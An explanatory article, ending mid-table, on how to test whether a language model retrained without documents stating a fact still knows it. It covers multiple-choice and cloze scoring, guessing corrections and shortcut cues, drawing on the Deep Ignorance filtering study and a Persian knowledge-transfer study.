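# Testing Whether a Retrained Language Model Still Knows a Withheld Fact

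## What can remain after documents are removed

A language model is a neural network that learns facts as it learns to predict text. After training on enough text about Albert Einstein, a model will continue the sentence "Albert Einstein died in" with "Princeton". Researchers who want to trace such a fact to its source, or to build a model that lacks it, can delete the documents that state it and retrain the model on the rest. They then have to check whether the new model still knows the fact, and the result depends on the test. A model may fail to write "Princeton" when asked where Einstein died, yet pick it out of four options, either because it knows the answer or because the options contain a clue.

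The running example is Einstein's death in Princeton, which Oji, Braun and colleagues (2026) use in *Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions* to show how a fact breaks down into a subject (Einstein), a relation (place of death) and an object (Princeton). The fact becomes a *withheld fact* once researchers delete its *supporting documents*, the training documents that state it or give direct evidence for it, such as an obituary. They then train the *retrained model* from scratch on the remaining data. The *unfiltered model* is the same model trained on the full data. *Residual knowledge* is any knowledge of the withheld fact that the retrained model still has, and a *test* is any method of checking for it.

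### Pretraining, deletion and retraining

Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model acquires most of what it knows. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) describes GPT-2, an early large model, as trained "simply to predict the next word in 40GB of Internet text". The model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position it assigns a probability to every possible next token, and training adjusts its parameters so that the token that really comes next gets a higher probability. The probability of a whole text is the product of these steps:

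p(s₁, …, sₙ) = p(s₁) × p(s₂ | s₁) × … × p(sₙ | s₁, …, sₙ₋₁)

A log-probability is the logarithm of the probability a model gives a token, so the log-probability of a sentence is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens. If a model gives "Princeton" a probability of 0.5 after "Albert Einstein died in", the log-probability of that token is about −0.7. If the probability is 0.01, the log-probability is about −4.6. A hidden state is the list of numbers that a layer of the network computes for a token before the model makes its prediction. Fine-tuning is further training of a pretrained model on a smaller dataset for a particular purpose, such as answering questions.

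This process records Einstein's place of death only as a change in probabilities and in the numbers that produce them, so a researcher can't look it up in the model directly. That is why there are several kinds of test and why they can disagree.

Deletion can also miss documents that support the fact. Nobody can read hundreds of gigabytes of text to find every mention of Einstein's death, so researchers search by name. Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, used software that matches mentions of people and places to database entries, and counted a document as relevant to a question if it contained both the subject of the question and the answer. In the Einstein example, that means every page that mentions both Einstein and Princeton. When they checked one such document by hand for each of 300 trivia questions, 33% held enough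 information to answer the question, another 27% held something relevant, and the remaining 40% or so were unrelated. This check estimates how many irrelevant documents the search includes. It doesn't measure how many supporting documents the search misses, which matters more here because those documents stay in the training data.

Retraining from scratch starts from random parameters, so the new model can learn the fact only from the text that remains. Unlearning changes an already trained model so that it stops showing some knowledge. This takes far less compute than a new pretraining run, but the model once learned the fact and may still hold it. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) cites a series of studies in which a few steps of adversarial fine-tuning defeated current unlearning methods. When an unlearned model answers wrongly, it may therefore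 have lost the fact or only stopped showing it. A test of a retrained model has to determine whether the model learned the fact from the remaining text.

The approach has precedents. Verga, Sun and colleagues (2020), in *Facts as Experts*, removed from their Wikipedia pretraining text every passage containing both the subject of a test question and its answer, then compared the scores of models pretrained with and without those passages. Kandpal and colleagues later trained a 4.8-billion-parameter model twice, once on a large web corpus and once on the same corpus without the documents relevant to a sample of trivia questions, which made it about 30% smaller. Removing the documents sharply reduced accuracy on questions that originally had many relevant documents.

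### Four reasons for a correct answer

If the retrained model still answers "Princeton", the filter may have missed some supporting documents. The model may have inferred the fact from the remaining text, or used a shortcut, which is a cue that lets it answer correctly without knowing the fact. The test itself may also have supplied the information.

GPT-2 is the best-known case of a model learning from material that a filter was meant to remove. Radford, Wu and colleagues, in *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*, deliberately removed non-English web pages from its training data. The model still scored 11.5 when translating French into English, more than they expected, on BLEU, which measures overlap with a human translation on a scale up to 100. That beat several systems built for translation without paired texts, though the best of these reached 33.5. A language detector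 found only 10MB of French in the 40GB corpus. Much of it was inside English pages, such as a French phrase that a speaker quotes and explains, or a politician's post that a news story gives in French and then in English. A filter that classifies whole pages keeps these fragments because the pages are mostly English.

GPT-2 scored only 5 BLEU when translating from English into French, slightly worse than replacing words one by one using a bilingual word list, so it had learned only some French. The two languages also share much of their vocabulary, which may have helped. And a model can learn a language from thousands of fragments, whereas Einstein's place of death may remain in only three stray sentences or in none.

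Oji and colleagues offer a closer parallel for single facts. They took a model pretrained on English and continued its pretraining on Persian text, after deleting evidence for 500 facts from the Persian. Their lightest filter deleted every sentence that named both the subject and the object. The researchers then looked at facts the model got wrong in English, which it was unlikely to have carried over from there. On these, it still chose the right answer out of five in Persian 30.1% of the time. When they deleted every sentence that named the subject, the figure fell to 24.4%, almost the same as for a model that had never been trained on Persian (24.1%). They hypothesize that the model learns from neighbouring sentences. For example, a biography might name Einstein in one sentence and say in the next that "he died at Princeton Hospital". A filter that looks for both names in one sentence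 would keep the pair.

A model can infer the withheld fact even if no remaining document states it. For example, pages on Einstein's career place him at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton from 1933, and a page on his house may say that he lived there until his death. Combining such hints is a legitimate way to reach the fact, and a filter that looks for statements of the fact will not prevent it. Verga and colleagues put this kind of reasoning first among their explanations for a correct answer, ahead of statistical bias in the questions and memorized text.

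A correct answer is not evidence of knowledge when the model can reach it by a shortcut. Oji and colleagues scored each model against two sets of wrong options: plausible rivals, such as other cities from the part of the world that a person's name suggests, and random answers to questions of the same type. The model trained without any Persian sentence naming the subjects chose correctly 32.4% of the time against the plausible rivals and 42.4% against the random ones. Only the wrong options differed, so the extra ten points come from the random ones being easier to rule out. A vague association between physicists and Princeton is enough to rule out Lima and Nairobi, but it helps much less with New York.

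A model can also guess an answer from the wording of a question without knowing the fact. In *Knowledgeable or Educated Guess?*, Cao, Lin and colleagues (2021) studied BERT, an older kind of model that fills in a blank, with queries such as "Steve Jobs was born in ___". On a standard set of facts, the five most common answers for each relation covered 48% of the questions, and BERT was right 30% of the time. The researchers then built a second set with answers spread evenly, so that the top five covered under 8%. BERT's five most frequent answers still made up 52% of its predictions, and its accuracy fell to 16%. Even with the subject blanked out, its guesses resembled the ones it made with the subject in place. Much of the earlier score had come from the match between the phrase "was born in" and the cities that were common in the questions. Guessing this way could help a model a lot on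 a withheld fact whose answer is London, but would help little if the answer is a small town like Princeton.

The test materials themselves can help the model answer. Researchers often put a few solved examples in the prompt to show the model the task, as Radford and colleagues did with pairs of English and French sentences. Cao and colleagues found that such examples taught BERT the type of answer, such as a city, but did not help it choose the right city. Background passages helped mainly when they contained the answer or when the model could reconstruct the answer from the rest of the passage.

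Fine-tuning before a test can leak answers in the same way. Verga and colleagues noticed that 75% of the answers in one of their test sets were also answers to questions in the fine-tuning data. Removing those fine-tuning questions lowered their comparison model's accuracy from 53.4% to 45.8%, about as much as filtering the pretraining text did (45.2%). With both filters, accuracy fell to 28.6%. Part of the loss may come from the smaller fine-tuning set, since fewer than half of the questions remained, but a researcher who filtered only the pretraining text would have credited the model with many answers that came from fine-tuning.

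The model retains knowledge of the fact if some documents were missed or if it can infer the fact, but not if it answers correctly only through shortcuts or help from the test. Inference and shortcuts are sometimes hard to tell apart. A rough test is whether the cue is about Einstein specifically or would have led the model to answer "Princeton" for any famous physicist who moved to America.

### Two comparisons

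Suppose the retrained model answers a third of the questions about withheld facts correctly. To interpret that score, researchers need to know how the unfiltered model and a model that cannot have learned the facts score on the same questions.

Testing the unfiltered model shows whether it knew the fact at all. Models answer questions about rare facts poorly even when no documents have been removed. BLOOM, a 176-billion-parameter model, answered about 25% of trivia questions correctly when its training data held around ten relevant documents, and over 55% when it held around ten thousand. In Kandpal and colleagues' retraining experiment, the unfiltered and retrained models both did poorly on rare facts, so the difference between them was small. If the unfiltered model cannot answer where Einstein died, the retrained model's failure to answer is not evidence that the filter worked.

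At the other end, the obvious reference point is the chance baseline, the score expected from random guessing, such as 20% with five options. It is often too low. The score of a model that cannot have learned the fact is the *empirical floor*, and shortcuts can push it well above chance. The accuracies that Oji and colleagues report in Persian, all with five options, show how much this changes the reading:

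| Training text | Plausible wrong options | Random wrong options |
|---|---|---|
| English only, no Persian | 26.0% | 31.4% |
| Full Persian text | 46.6% | 61.6% |
| Persian without sentences naming subject and object | 40.0% | 54.2% |
| Persian without any sentence naming the subject | 32.4% | 42.4% |
| Persian without a similar amount of random text | 47.2% | 61.4% |

The model trained without any mention of the subjects scores 12 points above chance on the plausible options and 22 points above chance on the random ones. Measured from the floor, the gains shrink to about 6 and 11 points. As a share of the distance between the floor and the unfiltered model, they are 31% and 36%, which are much more consistent than the raw scores. The last row shows that removing about the same volume of random text, with the facts left in, did not lower the model's score, so the filtered model's drop comes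 from the missing evidence and not from a smaller corpus.

These figures illustrate the arithmetic better than they measure the knowledge that remains after retraining from scratch, because every Persian model in the table started from the English one, which had already been trained on English text about many of these subjects. The researchers were studying how much of that knowledge carries over. The English-only model is also an imperfect floor, because it may well know the facts from English even though it cannot have learned them from Persian.

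Two training runs on the same data also produce different models. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, found that such models disagree most on infrequent words and on content words such as nouns, the kind of word that usually answers a factual question. A gap of a point or two between one retrained model and one unfiltered model may therefore be only variation between runs.

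### The tests

Six kinds of test are in common use, and each gets at Einstein's place of death differently:

- In multiple choice, the prompt lists several cities, Princeton among them, and the model picks one.
- In cloze scoring, the researcher compares the probability the model gives to "Albert Einstein died in Princeton" with the probability of the same sentence ending in Berlin or Zurich, without listing the candidates in the prompt.
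- In free generation, the model writes its own answer to "Where did Einstein die?" and a person or a program grades it.
- Reworded and indirect questions ask for the fact in other words, in another language or through a consequence, such as the US state in which Einstein died.
- A linear probe is a simple classifier or regression that researchers train on the model's hidden states to see whether they can read the answer there.
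- Relearning speed is the amount of further training the model needs before it answers correctly, on the theory that a model with residual knowledge will need less.

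## Multiple-choice accuracy and the chance baseline

Multiple choice is the easiest of these tests to run and grade. The prompt labels the options A to D, and the researcher either lets the model write a letter or takes whichever of the four letters the model gives the highest probability. Accuracy is the share of questions the model answers correctly. Retrained models are often base models, which have learned to continue text but not to follow instructions, so a test that only asks for a letter suits them better than a conversation.

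Small choices in the set-up can change the score. *Corpus Prevalence of Multiple-Choice Question Options* (2026) cites studies that found models very sensitive to the order of the options, and even to a stray space at the end of the question. In *BenchMarker*, Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues (2026) considered letter probabilities too brittle and had each model return its choice in a fixed format instead. In *Artifacts or Abduction*, Balepur, Ravichander and Rudinger (2024) gave a quarter of a point, the average score for a random guess, when a model replied with something other than one of the four letters. Marking these replies wrong instead did not change their conclusions.

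### Correcting for guessing

Some of the right letters will be lucky guesses. Suppose the model knows the answers to a share k of the questions and picks at random on the rest. Its expected accuracy is then

accuracy = k + (1 − k) × chance

and solving for k gives the correction for guessing:

k = (accuracy − chance) / (1 − chance)

With four options, chance is 25%, so a score of 40% corresponds to knowing (0.40 − 0.25) / 0.75 = 20% of the answers. A score at chance corresponds to 0% and a perfect score to 100%. With five options, the same 40% would correspond to 25%, so the correction also helps compare tests with different numbers of options.

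The formula holds only if the model either knows an answer or has no idea. Suppose the options are Princeton, New York, Berlin and Zurich, and the model has learned only that Einstein spent his last years in the United States. It can rule out Berlin and Zurich and guess between the other two. Over many questions like this it will score 50%, and the formula will give a third as the share of answers it knows, when it knows none. The formula also fails if the options contain a shortcut.

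A model that guesses blindly will rarely score exactly 25% either. On n independent questions, the standard error of its score, which is the typical distance between the score and 25%, is

√(0.25 × 0.75 / n)

With four options per question, the standard error of a guessing model's score is 4.3 percentage points on 100 questions, so it could easily score 30% and could even score 33% by luck. On 1,000 questions the standard error is 1.4 points. By convention, researchers start to doubt that a score is luck when it is about two standard errors from chance, so telling 30% apart from guessing takes around 300 questions. These questions must cover many withheld facts, because a blind guess at a single fact, such as Einstein's place of death, is right one time in four, and rewording the question does not produce an independent guess. The calculation also leaves out the differences between training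 runs that Fehlauer and colleagues measured.

### The Deep Ignorance models

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, with and without text on dual-use biology (research that could serve both medicine and misuse). They tested the models on WMDP-Bio, a public set of 1,273 four-option questions that subject experts wrote to cover harmless knowledge as a proxy for dangerous knowledge.

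The researchers trained each model on 550 billion tokens. The first 500 billion were web pages. The last 50 billion were half web pages and half scientific papers, encyclopedia articles and instruction-following examples. They trained the unfiltered model only until it passed 50% on the benchmark and used the rest of their budget for the filtering experiments.

To build the filter, they had a larger language model extract specialist terms from 15,231 papers on the target topics, and kept 6,178 terms that seldom appear in other biology papers. They then made two main versions:

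- The strong filter deleted every document that contained two or more of the terms. This removed 8.42% of the documents in the first stage of training and 9.36% in the second.
- The weak filter did the same in the first stage. In the second, a small classifier reviewed the flagged documents and deleted only those it rated as relevant, which came to 4.96%.

The filtered models went through some of the remaining text a second time, so that every model trained on the same number of tokens.

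The list of terms caught 98% of the relevant held-out documents, but in the more varied of two test sets, over half of the documents it flagged were irrelevant. Most of the labelled documents were scientific papers or rewritten versions of them, so the filter may do worse on news stories or forum posts. It also targets a topic, whereas the Einstein example requires deleting the evidence for one fact. WMDP-Bio was released without a record of which paper each question came from, so O'Brien and colleagues could not confirm that they had removed the supporting documents for any particular question.

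### An audit of the questions

Before relying on the benchmark, O'Brien and colleagues checked how well one can do on it without knowing any biology. Always picking the longest option scores 46%, which is 21 points above chance, because people who write test questions often make the right answer longer by adding the qualifications it needs to be strictly true.

They then gave three larger models the four options without the question. Llama 3.3 70B scored 54.67%, Llama 4 Scout 51.38% and OLMo 2 32B 50.12%. One possible explanation is that the benchmark was in the models' training data, but Llama 3.3, which scored highest, has a stated knowledge cutoff of December 2023, three months before the benchmark came out.

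All three models chose correctly on 405 of the questions, or 31.81%. If their successes had been unrelated, they would have coincided on only about 180, so the models were largely responding to the same cues. O'Brien and colleagues labelled these 405 the shortcut questions and set them aside, which left 868 that they call robust. They report these scores:

| Model | All 1,273 questions | 405 shortcut questions | 868 robust questions |
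|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 52.79% | 73.33% | 43.20% |
| Strong filter | 39.91% | 49.14% | 34.68% |
| Weak filter | 41.16% | 56.79% | 33.87% |

The strong filter's two partial scores combine to 39.3% overall, not the printed 39.91%, but this eight-question discrepancy affects nothing below. The release page for the unfiltered model, *deep-ignorance-unfiltered*, from EleutherAI, the research group that led the project, also lists slightly different robust scores of 42.97% for the unfiltered model and 35.37% for the strong filter. Differences of less than one percentage point between these models are therefore not worth interpreting.

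### Reading the scores

The strong-filter model scored 39.91% on the full benchmark, about twelve standard errors above chance, which rules out blind guessing. This does not show that the model knows any of the withheld facts, because the longest-option rule scores six points higher, and cues of that kind could in principle account for every correct answer. The model may not have used such cues, though, since a model that ignored length, knew a fifth of the answers and guessed the rest would score about the same.

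The robust questions give a clearer result. The model answered 301 of 868 correctly (34.68%), where guessing would give 217 (25%). The standard error at chance is 1.47 points, so the model scored 6.6 standard errors above chance. Corrected for guessing, that corresponds to knowing 13% of the answers. Something other than luck accounts for the extra 84 correct answers. It could be residual knowledge, sensible inference from the general biology that the filter left in, or shortcuts that the audit missed.

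Shortcuts probably remain in the question set. A question was removed only if all three models got it right without seeing it, so one that two of them could guess stayed in. By the published scores, Llama 3.3 got about 696 questions right. Subtracting the 405 removed questions leaves about 291 of the remaining 868, or 33.5%. The same calculation gives 28.7% and 26.8% for the other two models. The strong-filter model, which did see the questions, got ten more of these 868 right than Llama 3.3.

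That comparison may overstate how well the filtered model could guess. Llama 3.3 is ten times its size and was trained on unfiltered text, so it may know enough biology to make better guesses from the options. But the comparison shows that 25% is too low a baseline even for the robust questions, and that 34.68% could be close to the accuracy a model can reach by guessing from the options alone. The most direct check would be to give the filtered model the options without the questions.

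The unfiltered model scored 8.5 points higher than the filtered model on the robust questions, with 375 right against 301 (the standard error of the difference is about 2.3 points). Filtering is the likely cause, because the two models had the same architecture and amount of training. But each setting had only one training run, so some of the gap may be variation between runs. The models trained with the weak and strong filters differed by only seven correct answers, which is too few to distinguish the filters on this test.

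EleutherAI also trained versions with other combinations of filters, which help test whether missed documents explain the remaining score. The mildest version deleted only 0.94% of the first-stage documents and 2.02% of the second-stage documents, and it lowered the robust score from 42.97% to 38.02%. The four stricter versions scored between 33.99% and 36.75%, in no clear order. If missed documents were raising the score, stricter filtering should have kept lowering it. It didn't, which suggests that the remaining points come from shortcuts and general biology. This evidence is not strong, because every version starts from the same list of terms and misses any document that contains fewer than two of them.

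*Deep Ignorance*, EleutherAI's blog post accompanying the paper, states that the best filters bring the benchmark down to "near-random chance". Based on the numbers above, this overstates the drop in multiple-choice accuracy, but it fits the cloze results in the next section.

Even a score near chance would not have shown that a model lacked the knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues also took the unfiltered model, which had trained on all the biology, and applied circuit breaking, an unlearning method that scrambles a model's hidden states when it processes text on the target topic. It then scored 29.49% on the robust questions, lower than any model that relied on data filtering alone. Multiple choice alone would suggest that it knew less than those models, but later fine-tuning undoes the effect of circuit breaking.

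### What the shortcut questions measure

The unfiltered model scored 73.33% on the 405 shortcut questions, which seems to confirm the audit's view that they are contaminated, but the filtered models' scores complicate this. Deleting biology text should not make a model worse at picking the longest option, so if the unfiltered model had relied on cues like that, filtering would have left its score roughly unchanged. The strong filter lowered it by 24 points, nearly three times the drop on the robust questions. The filter caused a net loss of about 172 correct answers, 98 of them on shortcut questions.

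So the unfiltered model must have answered many of these questions using biology it had learned. The three larger models may have done something similar when they saw only the options, and research on options-only answering suggests how.

Balepur and colleagues introduced the test for prompted language models in 2024. Earlier researchers had trained classifiers on half of each test item, such as one sentence from a task that requires comparing two, and found that they often did well. Balepur and colleagues showed that ordinary models could do the same after a few solved examples in the prompt. They tried four models on three benchmarks: ARC (school science questions), MMLU (exam questions in 57 subjects) and HellaSwag (choosing the likeliest continuation of an everyday scene). In 11 of the 12 combinations, the model scored higher than a baseline that always picks the most common correct letter.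 The largest margin was 33 points, for LLaMA-2 70B on HellaSwag. Larger models tended to do better.

They tested three explanations. The first was that the models had memorized the test. To check, they gave the models each question with the correct answer printed as all four options, or with the options left blank, so that only a model that remembered the right letter could beat the chance baseline. The models did so only once, by a small margin. Exact memorization is therefore unlikely, although this check wouldn't detect a model that had seen the questions with the options in another order.

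The second was that some answers look right on their own. The researchers showed the models one option at a time, asked whether it was true, and worked out how often a model would be right if it chose at random among the options it had accepted. On ARC and MMLU the models did worse this way than when they saw all four options together, so comparing the options helped them. If three options are Berlin, Zurich and Bern and the fourth is Princeton, a model may choose Princeton because it is the only American city.

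The last explanation was that the models inferred the missing question from the options. Einstein lived in Berlin, Zurich, Bern and Princeton, and a model that notices this may guess that the question is about him. Balepur and colleagues had LLaMA-2 write a question to fit a set of ARC options and then answer it. In 43 sampled cases its question was answerable and led it to the right option, and in 42% of those the question had the same meaning as the original. Guessing the question well enough to answer it takes knowledge of the subject, so a correct answer reached this way is better evidence of knowledge than one reached by picking the odd one out.

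*BenchMarker* builds a test on that distinction. Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues gave three 2025 models only the answer options and asked them to choose an answer, then guess the question. The test flags an item for shortcuts only if the models choose correctly and a judge model finds that their guessed question doesn't match the real one. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, the models solved 83% of the items from the options alone, but the test flagged only 6%. Across the audit's 12 benchmarks, models were about as accurate on flagged items as on the others. The judge agreed with human labels 82% of the time, so individual flags are uncertain, but the drop on TruthfulQA is too large for judge errors to explain.

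If the same holds for WMDP-Bio, removing the 405 questions discarded many good tests of biology along with some bad ones. The robust score would then be a fairly safe measure of knowledge in a model that still has it, but it would understate how much the unfiltered model knew and how much the filter removed. The full-benchmark score errs in the other direction, since option length alone can raise it to 46%. Reporting both, as O'Brien and colleagues do, is better than choosing one. How models answer correctly without seeing the question is still partly unexplained, and *Corpus Prevalence of Multiple-Choice Question Options* describes the mechanism as unclear two years after the original study.

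### Unfamiliarity with the format

A filtered model could also score badly for a reason unrelated to what it knows. The filter may delete exam papers and study guides, and a model that has seen fewer of them may be worse at multiple-choice questions on any subject.

To test whether the multiple-choice format was holding the filtered model back, O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned two finished models on 98,764 multiple-choice documents from MMLU's training set. They first ran the filter over these documents so that they wouldn't supply the missing biology, a kind of leak that Verga and colleagues found in their own fine-tuning data. On the robust questions, the unfiltered model rose from 43.55% to 45.62% and the weak-filter model from 33.87% to 35.83%. Each gained about two points, or 17 to 18 questions, and the gap between them stayed at just under ten points. If the format had been holding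 the filtered model back, that model should have gained more than the unfiltered one.

O'Brien and colleagues conclude that the models were already used to the format, because the last stage of their training included 28.6 million instruction-following documents, many of them multiple-choice questions. This is convincing for the weak-filter model. The researchers did not run the control on the strong-filter model, which lost nearly twice as many documents from that stage, so interpreting its 34.68% accuracy requires assuming that the control would give the same result there.

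### Writing better options

Researchers can avoid some of these problems by writing their own questions about withheld facts, but the fixes tend to introduce new problems. HellaSwag had the highest options-only scores in the 2024 study, and it was the only one of the three benchmarks where people wrote the right answers and a model wrote the wrong ones. A difference in style is enough to reveal the right answer, so Balepur and colleagues advise producing all the options in the same way.

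Controlling for answer length can itself give test-takers a clue. When O'Brien and colleagues had a language model write 1,000 new questions for a later experiment, they asked for options of similar length and told it to try not to make the correct answer the longest. If the model always followed the second instruction, a test-taker who ruled out the longest option and guessed among the other three would be right one time in three instead of one in four.

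The 2026 audit found the same trade-off in published benchmarks. GoldenSwag, a revision of HellaSwag, cut the share of questions with uneven option lengths from 52% to 43%, but the share with grammatical mismatches between question and options rose from 68% to 79%. MMLU-Pro made MMLU harder by adding options that a language model wrote to be wrong, but the share of questions with a correct option marked wrong rose from 10% to 22%. Balepur and colleagues also found that models averaged 75% on questions with two or more writing errors and 83% on the rest. Errors like these can make a retrained model miss a question whose answer it knows, and the researcher will then count the fact as removed.

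*Your Benchmark Is Not Saturated* (2026) proposes having many questions share one pool of all their right and wrong options. With 100 four-option questions and no repeated options, the pool has 400 entries and a blind guess is right one time in 400. The realistic chance baseline is higher, because a question about a place rules out every entry that isn't a place. The researcher can also use the pool to check for guessing by deleting the correct answers to some questions, telling the model that a question may have no answer, and counting how often it still answers the questions whose answers were deleted. If a retrained model chooses Princeton as the place where Einstein died, but chooses New York once Princeton is removed, it was probably picking the most plausible American city both times, and its choice of Princeton is weak evidence that it knew where he died.

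## Ranking candidate answers by probability

Cloze scoring keeps the options out of the prompt, so the model cannot answer by picking the longest one or the odd one out. The model also doesn't have to write an answer or even an option letter, so the method suits small base models.

Qian, Samuel and colleagues (2026), in *How to Evaluate When You Don't Know How to Evaluate?*, compared cloze scoring with lettered options and a hybrid of the two on models of 2 billion parameters. They preferred set-ups whose scores rose steadily during training, were clearly above chance and ranked the models consistently. Cloze scoring won 76% of its head-to-head comparisons and lettered options won 20%. On three models of 7 billion parameters or more, the gap narrowed to 61% against 38%. These criteria favour steady scores, which do not necessarily reflect knowledge, but they matter for retrained models, which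 tend to be small because each one requires a full training run.

### Scoring Einstein's place of death

The procedure has five steps:

1. Write a template for the relation, such as "[person] died in [place]", and fill in the person.
2. Fill in each candidate in turn, to get "Albert Einstein died in Princeton", "Albert Einstein died in Berlin" and so on.
3. Run the model over each sentence and record the log-probability it gives each token of the candidate, based on the words before it.
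4. Add up these log-probabilities and divide the sum by the candidate's length.
5. Take the candidate with the highest score as the model's answer.

To see what the division in step 4 does, suppose the answer key gives the place as "Princeton, New Jersey". The numbers here are invented:

| Candidate | Log-probability of each token | Sum | Average per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Princeton, New Jersey | −1.9, −1.2, −0.3, −0.1 | −3.5 | −0.9 |
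| New York | −2.1, −0.1 | −2.2 | −1.1 |
| Berlin | −2.3 | −2.3 | −2.3 |
| Zurich | −3.0 | −3.0 | −3.0 |

The model assigns "Princeton" the highest probability as a first word, but ranking the answers by the sum of their token log-probabilities puts the right answer last. Each extra token adds another negative number, so longer answers tend to score lower. *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models* (2024) warns that ranking by the sum may often default to the shortest answer. Dividing each sum by the answer's number of tokens puts the right answer first.

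Dividing by length can also make the ranking worse. If the answer key says only "Princeton", the sum ranks it first at −1.9, but the average ranks New York first at −1.1. "York" is almost certain after "New", which raises the average for the whole name. Oostermeijer (2026), in *Accuracy and Normalized Accuracy under Length Bias*, found that dividing by length frequently over-corrects in this way and favours longer answers. His alternative assumes an explicit prior distribution over answer lengths and computes each candidate's probability under it. It showed less length bias than the sum or the average and needs no extra runs of the model.

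An answer's length in tokens also depends on how the model splits up words. In the vocabulary of the model that *Multilingual LAMA* (2021) tested with templates such as "[X] was born in [Y]", "Hamburg" is one token but the French "Hambourg" is two. EleutherAI's blog post *multiple choice normalization* points out that two models that assign the same probability to every text will get different per-token scores if they split the text differently. Dividing by the number of bytes instead of tokens avoids this. The problem does not arise between a retrained model and its unfiltered counterpart if they share a tokenizer, but it does when a researcher compares them with an outside model.

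### Correcting for popular answers

A candidate can also score well because it is a common phrase. Many people die in New York, so a model may give "New York" a high probability after "died in" whoever the subject is. This is the habit that Cao and colleagues found in BERT. *Surface Form Competition* (2021) proposes scoring each candidate by how much the question raises its probability:

score = log P(answer | question) − log P(answer | neutral text)

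Suppose that after "The man died in" the model gives New York a log-probability of −2.5 and Princeton −8.0. New York then scores −2.2 − (−2.5) = 0.3. Princeton, with −1.9 after Einstein's name, scores −1.9 − (−8.0) = 6.1 and ranks well above New York. The score isolates what Einstein's name contributes, which is close to what a researcher wants to know about a withheld fact. The drawback is that a little relevant knowledge can raise a rare name's score a lot. A model that had learned only that Einstein lived in New Jersey could rank every small town there above New York.

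No rule is best on every benchmark. Gu, Tafjord and colleagues (2024), in *OLMES*, a proposed standard for evaluation, tried four rules with 15 models on ten benchmarks. For all 15 models, dividing by the number of characters gave the highest score on HellaSwag, and correcting for popularity gave the highest score on OpenBookQA, a set of science questions. Such choices can also change how models compare. Qian and colleagues ranked six Norwegian models under two set-ups that differed in five ways, including the length correction and the use of lettered options, and the second ranking largely reversed the first.

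A researcher who tries several rules on a retrained model could therefore pick the one that makes the filter look best. It is safer to choose the rule beforehand, or to base the choice on how well it works on facts that stayed in the training data. Any remaining bias will also affect the empirical floor, as long as the researcher scores the floor model with the same rule and candidates.

Some researchers skip the ranking and report only the probability of the right answer. *LUMOS* (2026) uses the length-corrected version, (p₁ × … × pₙ)^(1/n), which is the exponential of the average log-probability. This measure can detect a rise from 1% to 5% even when the ranking stays the same, and Qian and colleagues found that answer probability gave a much better signal than accuracy in their small models. For a withheld fact, it could show that the model gives Princeton extra probability without ranking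 it first. But a probability of 5% is hard to interpret without knowing what probability a model that cannot have learned the fact would give.

### Questions that do not convert

Some multiple-choice questions make no sense without their options. O'Brien and colleagues therefore dropped 197 of the 1,273 WMDP-Bio questions (15%) before running a cloze version of the benchmark on the other 1,076. They used OpenAI's o3 model to identify the questions to drop, mainly those that refer to their options or have options that refer to one another.

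Ranking by probability works poorly for "None of the above" because the model has not seen the options that the phrase rules out. The phrase's probability as a continuation depends instead on how often it appears in exam papers. Comparison questions have a related problem. If a question asks which of New York, Boston and Chicago is closest to the place where Einstein died, New York is right only because nothing nearer is on the list. Other questions need only a small edit. "In which of the following cities did Einstein die?" refers to its options, but it can be rewritten as "In which city did Einstein die?" without changing what it asks. Some of the 197 questions may have been usable after such an edit.

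On the remaining questions, the filtered models scored at about chance, which is the result EleutherAI describes as "near-random chance". The strong-filter model scored higher, 34.68%, on the robust multiple-choice questions, but so did the unfiltered model, which scored 43.20% there and only 36.34% on the cloze version. After correction for guessing, the unfiltered model's scores correspond to 24% and 15% of answers, so the cloze version detected less knowledge that filtering could remove. The comparison is rough because the two sets contain different questions and the cloze set still includes many of the shortcut questions.

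Results from outside models also suggest that the cloze version misses knowledge. Gemma-3 4B, an open model from Google, beat the unfiltered model by nine points on robust multiple choice but tied with it on cloze (36.15%). Many of the benchmark's answers are long phrases, and a model can know the substance of an answer but give a low probability to a particular wording. A score at chance on such questions is weak evidence that the knowledge is gone. Cloze scoring suits city names better because there are few ways to write them.

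### The SIFT experiment

Oji and colleagues built their Persian study around answers of this kind. Their dataset, SIFT (Stratified Intervention Facts for Transfer), has 500 facts, 25 for each of 20 relations such as capital, occupation and place of death. Claude Opus 4.6, a language model, generated candidates, and a native Persian speaker checked them against Wikidata and Wikipedia. Of the facts, 386 concern subjects known around the world and 114 people and things from the Persian-speaking world.

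The researchers chose the facts so that deletion would be possible and would matter. They left out subjects such as Iran, Russia and Samsung, because a handful of such subjects accounted for about 6% of all the Persian text. They listed every correct answer in every Persian spelling. Stephen Hawking worked on both cosmology and physics, for example, so a filter that covered only cosmology would have kept sentences linking him to physics.

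The researchers started from a 180-million-parameter model trained on English text and code, and used a version enlarged to 572 million parameters by a method that preserves its outputs. They then continued training it on up to 60.5 billion tokens of Persian web text, mixing in English text and code equal to about 12% of the Persian to keep it from forgetting what it had learned. The light filter, which deleted sentences naming both the subject and the object of a fact, removed 0.61% of the Persian tokens. The strict filter, which deleted every sentence naming a subject, removed 8.50%, and the random-removal control removed 7.79%. Another version of the Persian text replaced the sentences deleted by the strict filter with neutral sentences containing the subject's name, for a net loss of 8.09%.

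For the test, a native speaker wrote five Persian templates per relation instead of translating English ones, because translated templates often contain unnatural grammar. The researchers scored the whole sentence and divided by its length, since the object can fall in the middle of a Persian sentence. They averaged each candidate's score over the five templates and chose the candidate with the highest average out of five. One pass through the test therefore requires scoring 500 × 5 × 5 = 12,500 sentences. Accuracy on single templates varied little, with a standard deviation of at most 5.2 points for any model.

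The accuracies in the earlier table can also be laid out as steps, starting with the model that had no Persian training and adding the text back in stages:

| Persian text available to the model | Hard distractors | Random distractors |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26.0% | 31.4% |
| All sentences that do not name a subject | 32.4% (+6.4) | 42.4% (+11.0) |
| Also those that name a subject without its object | 40.0% (+7.6) | 54.2% (+11.8) |
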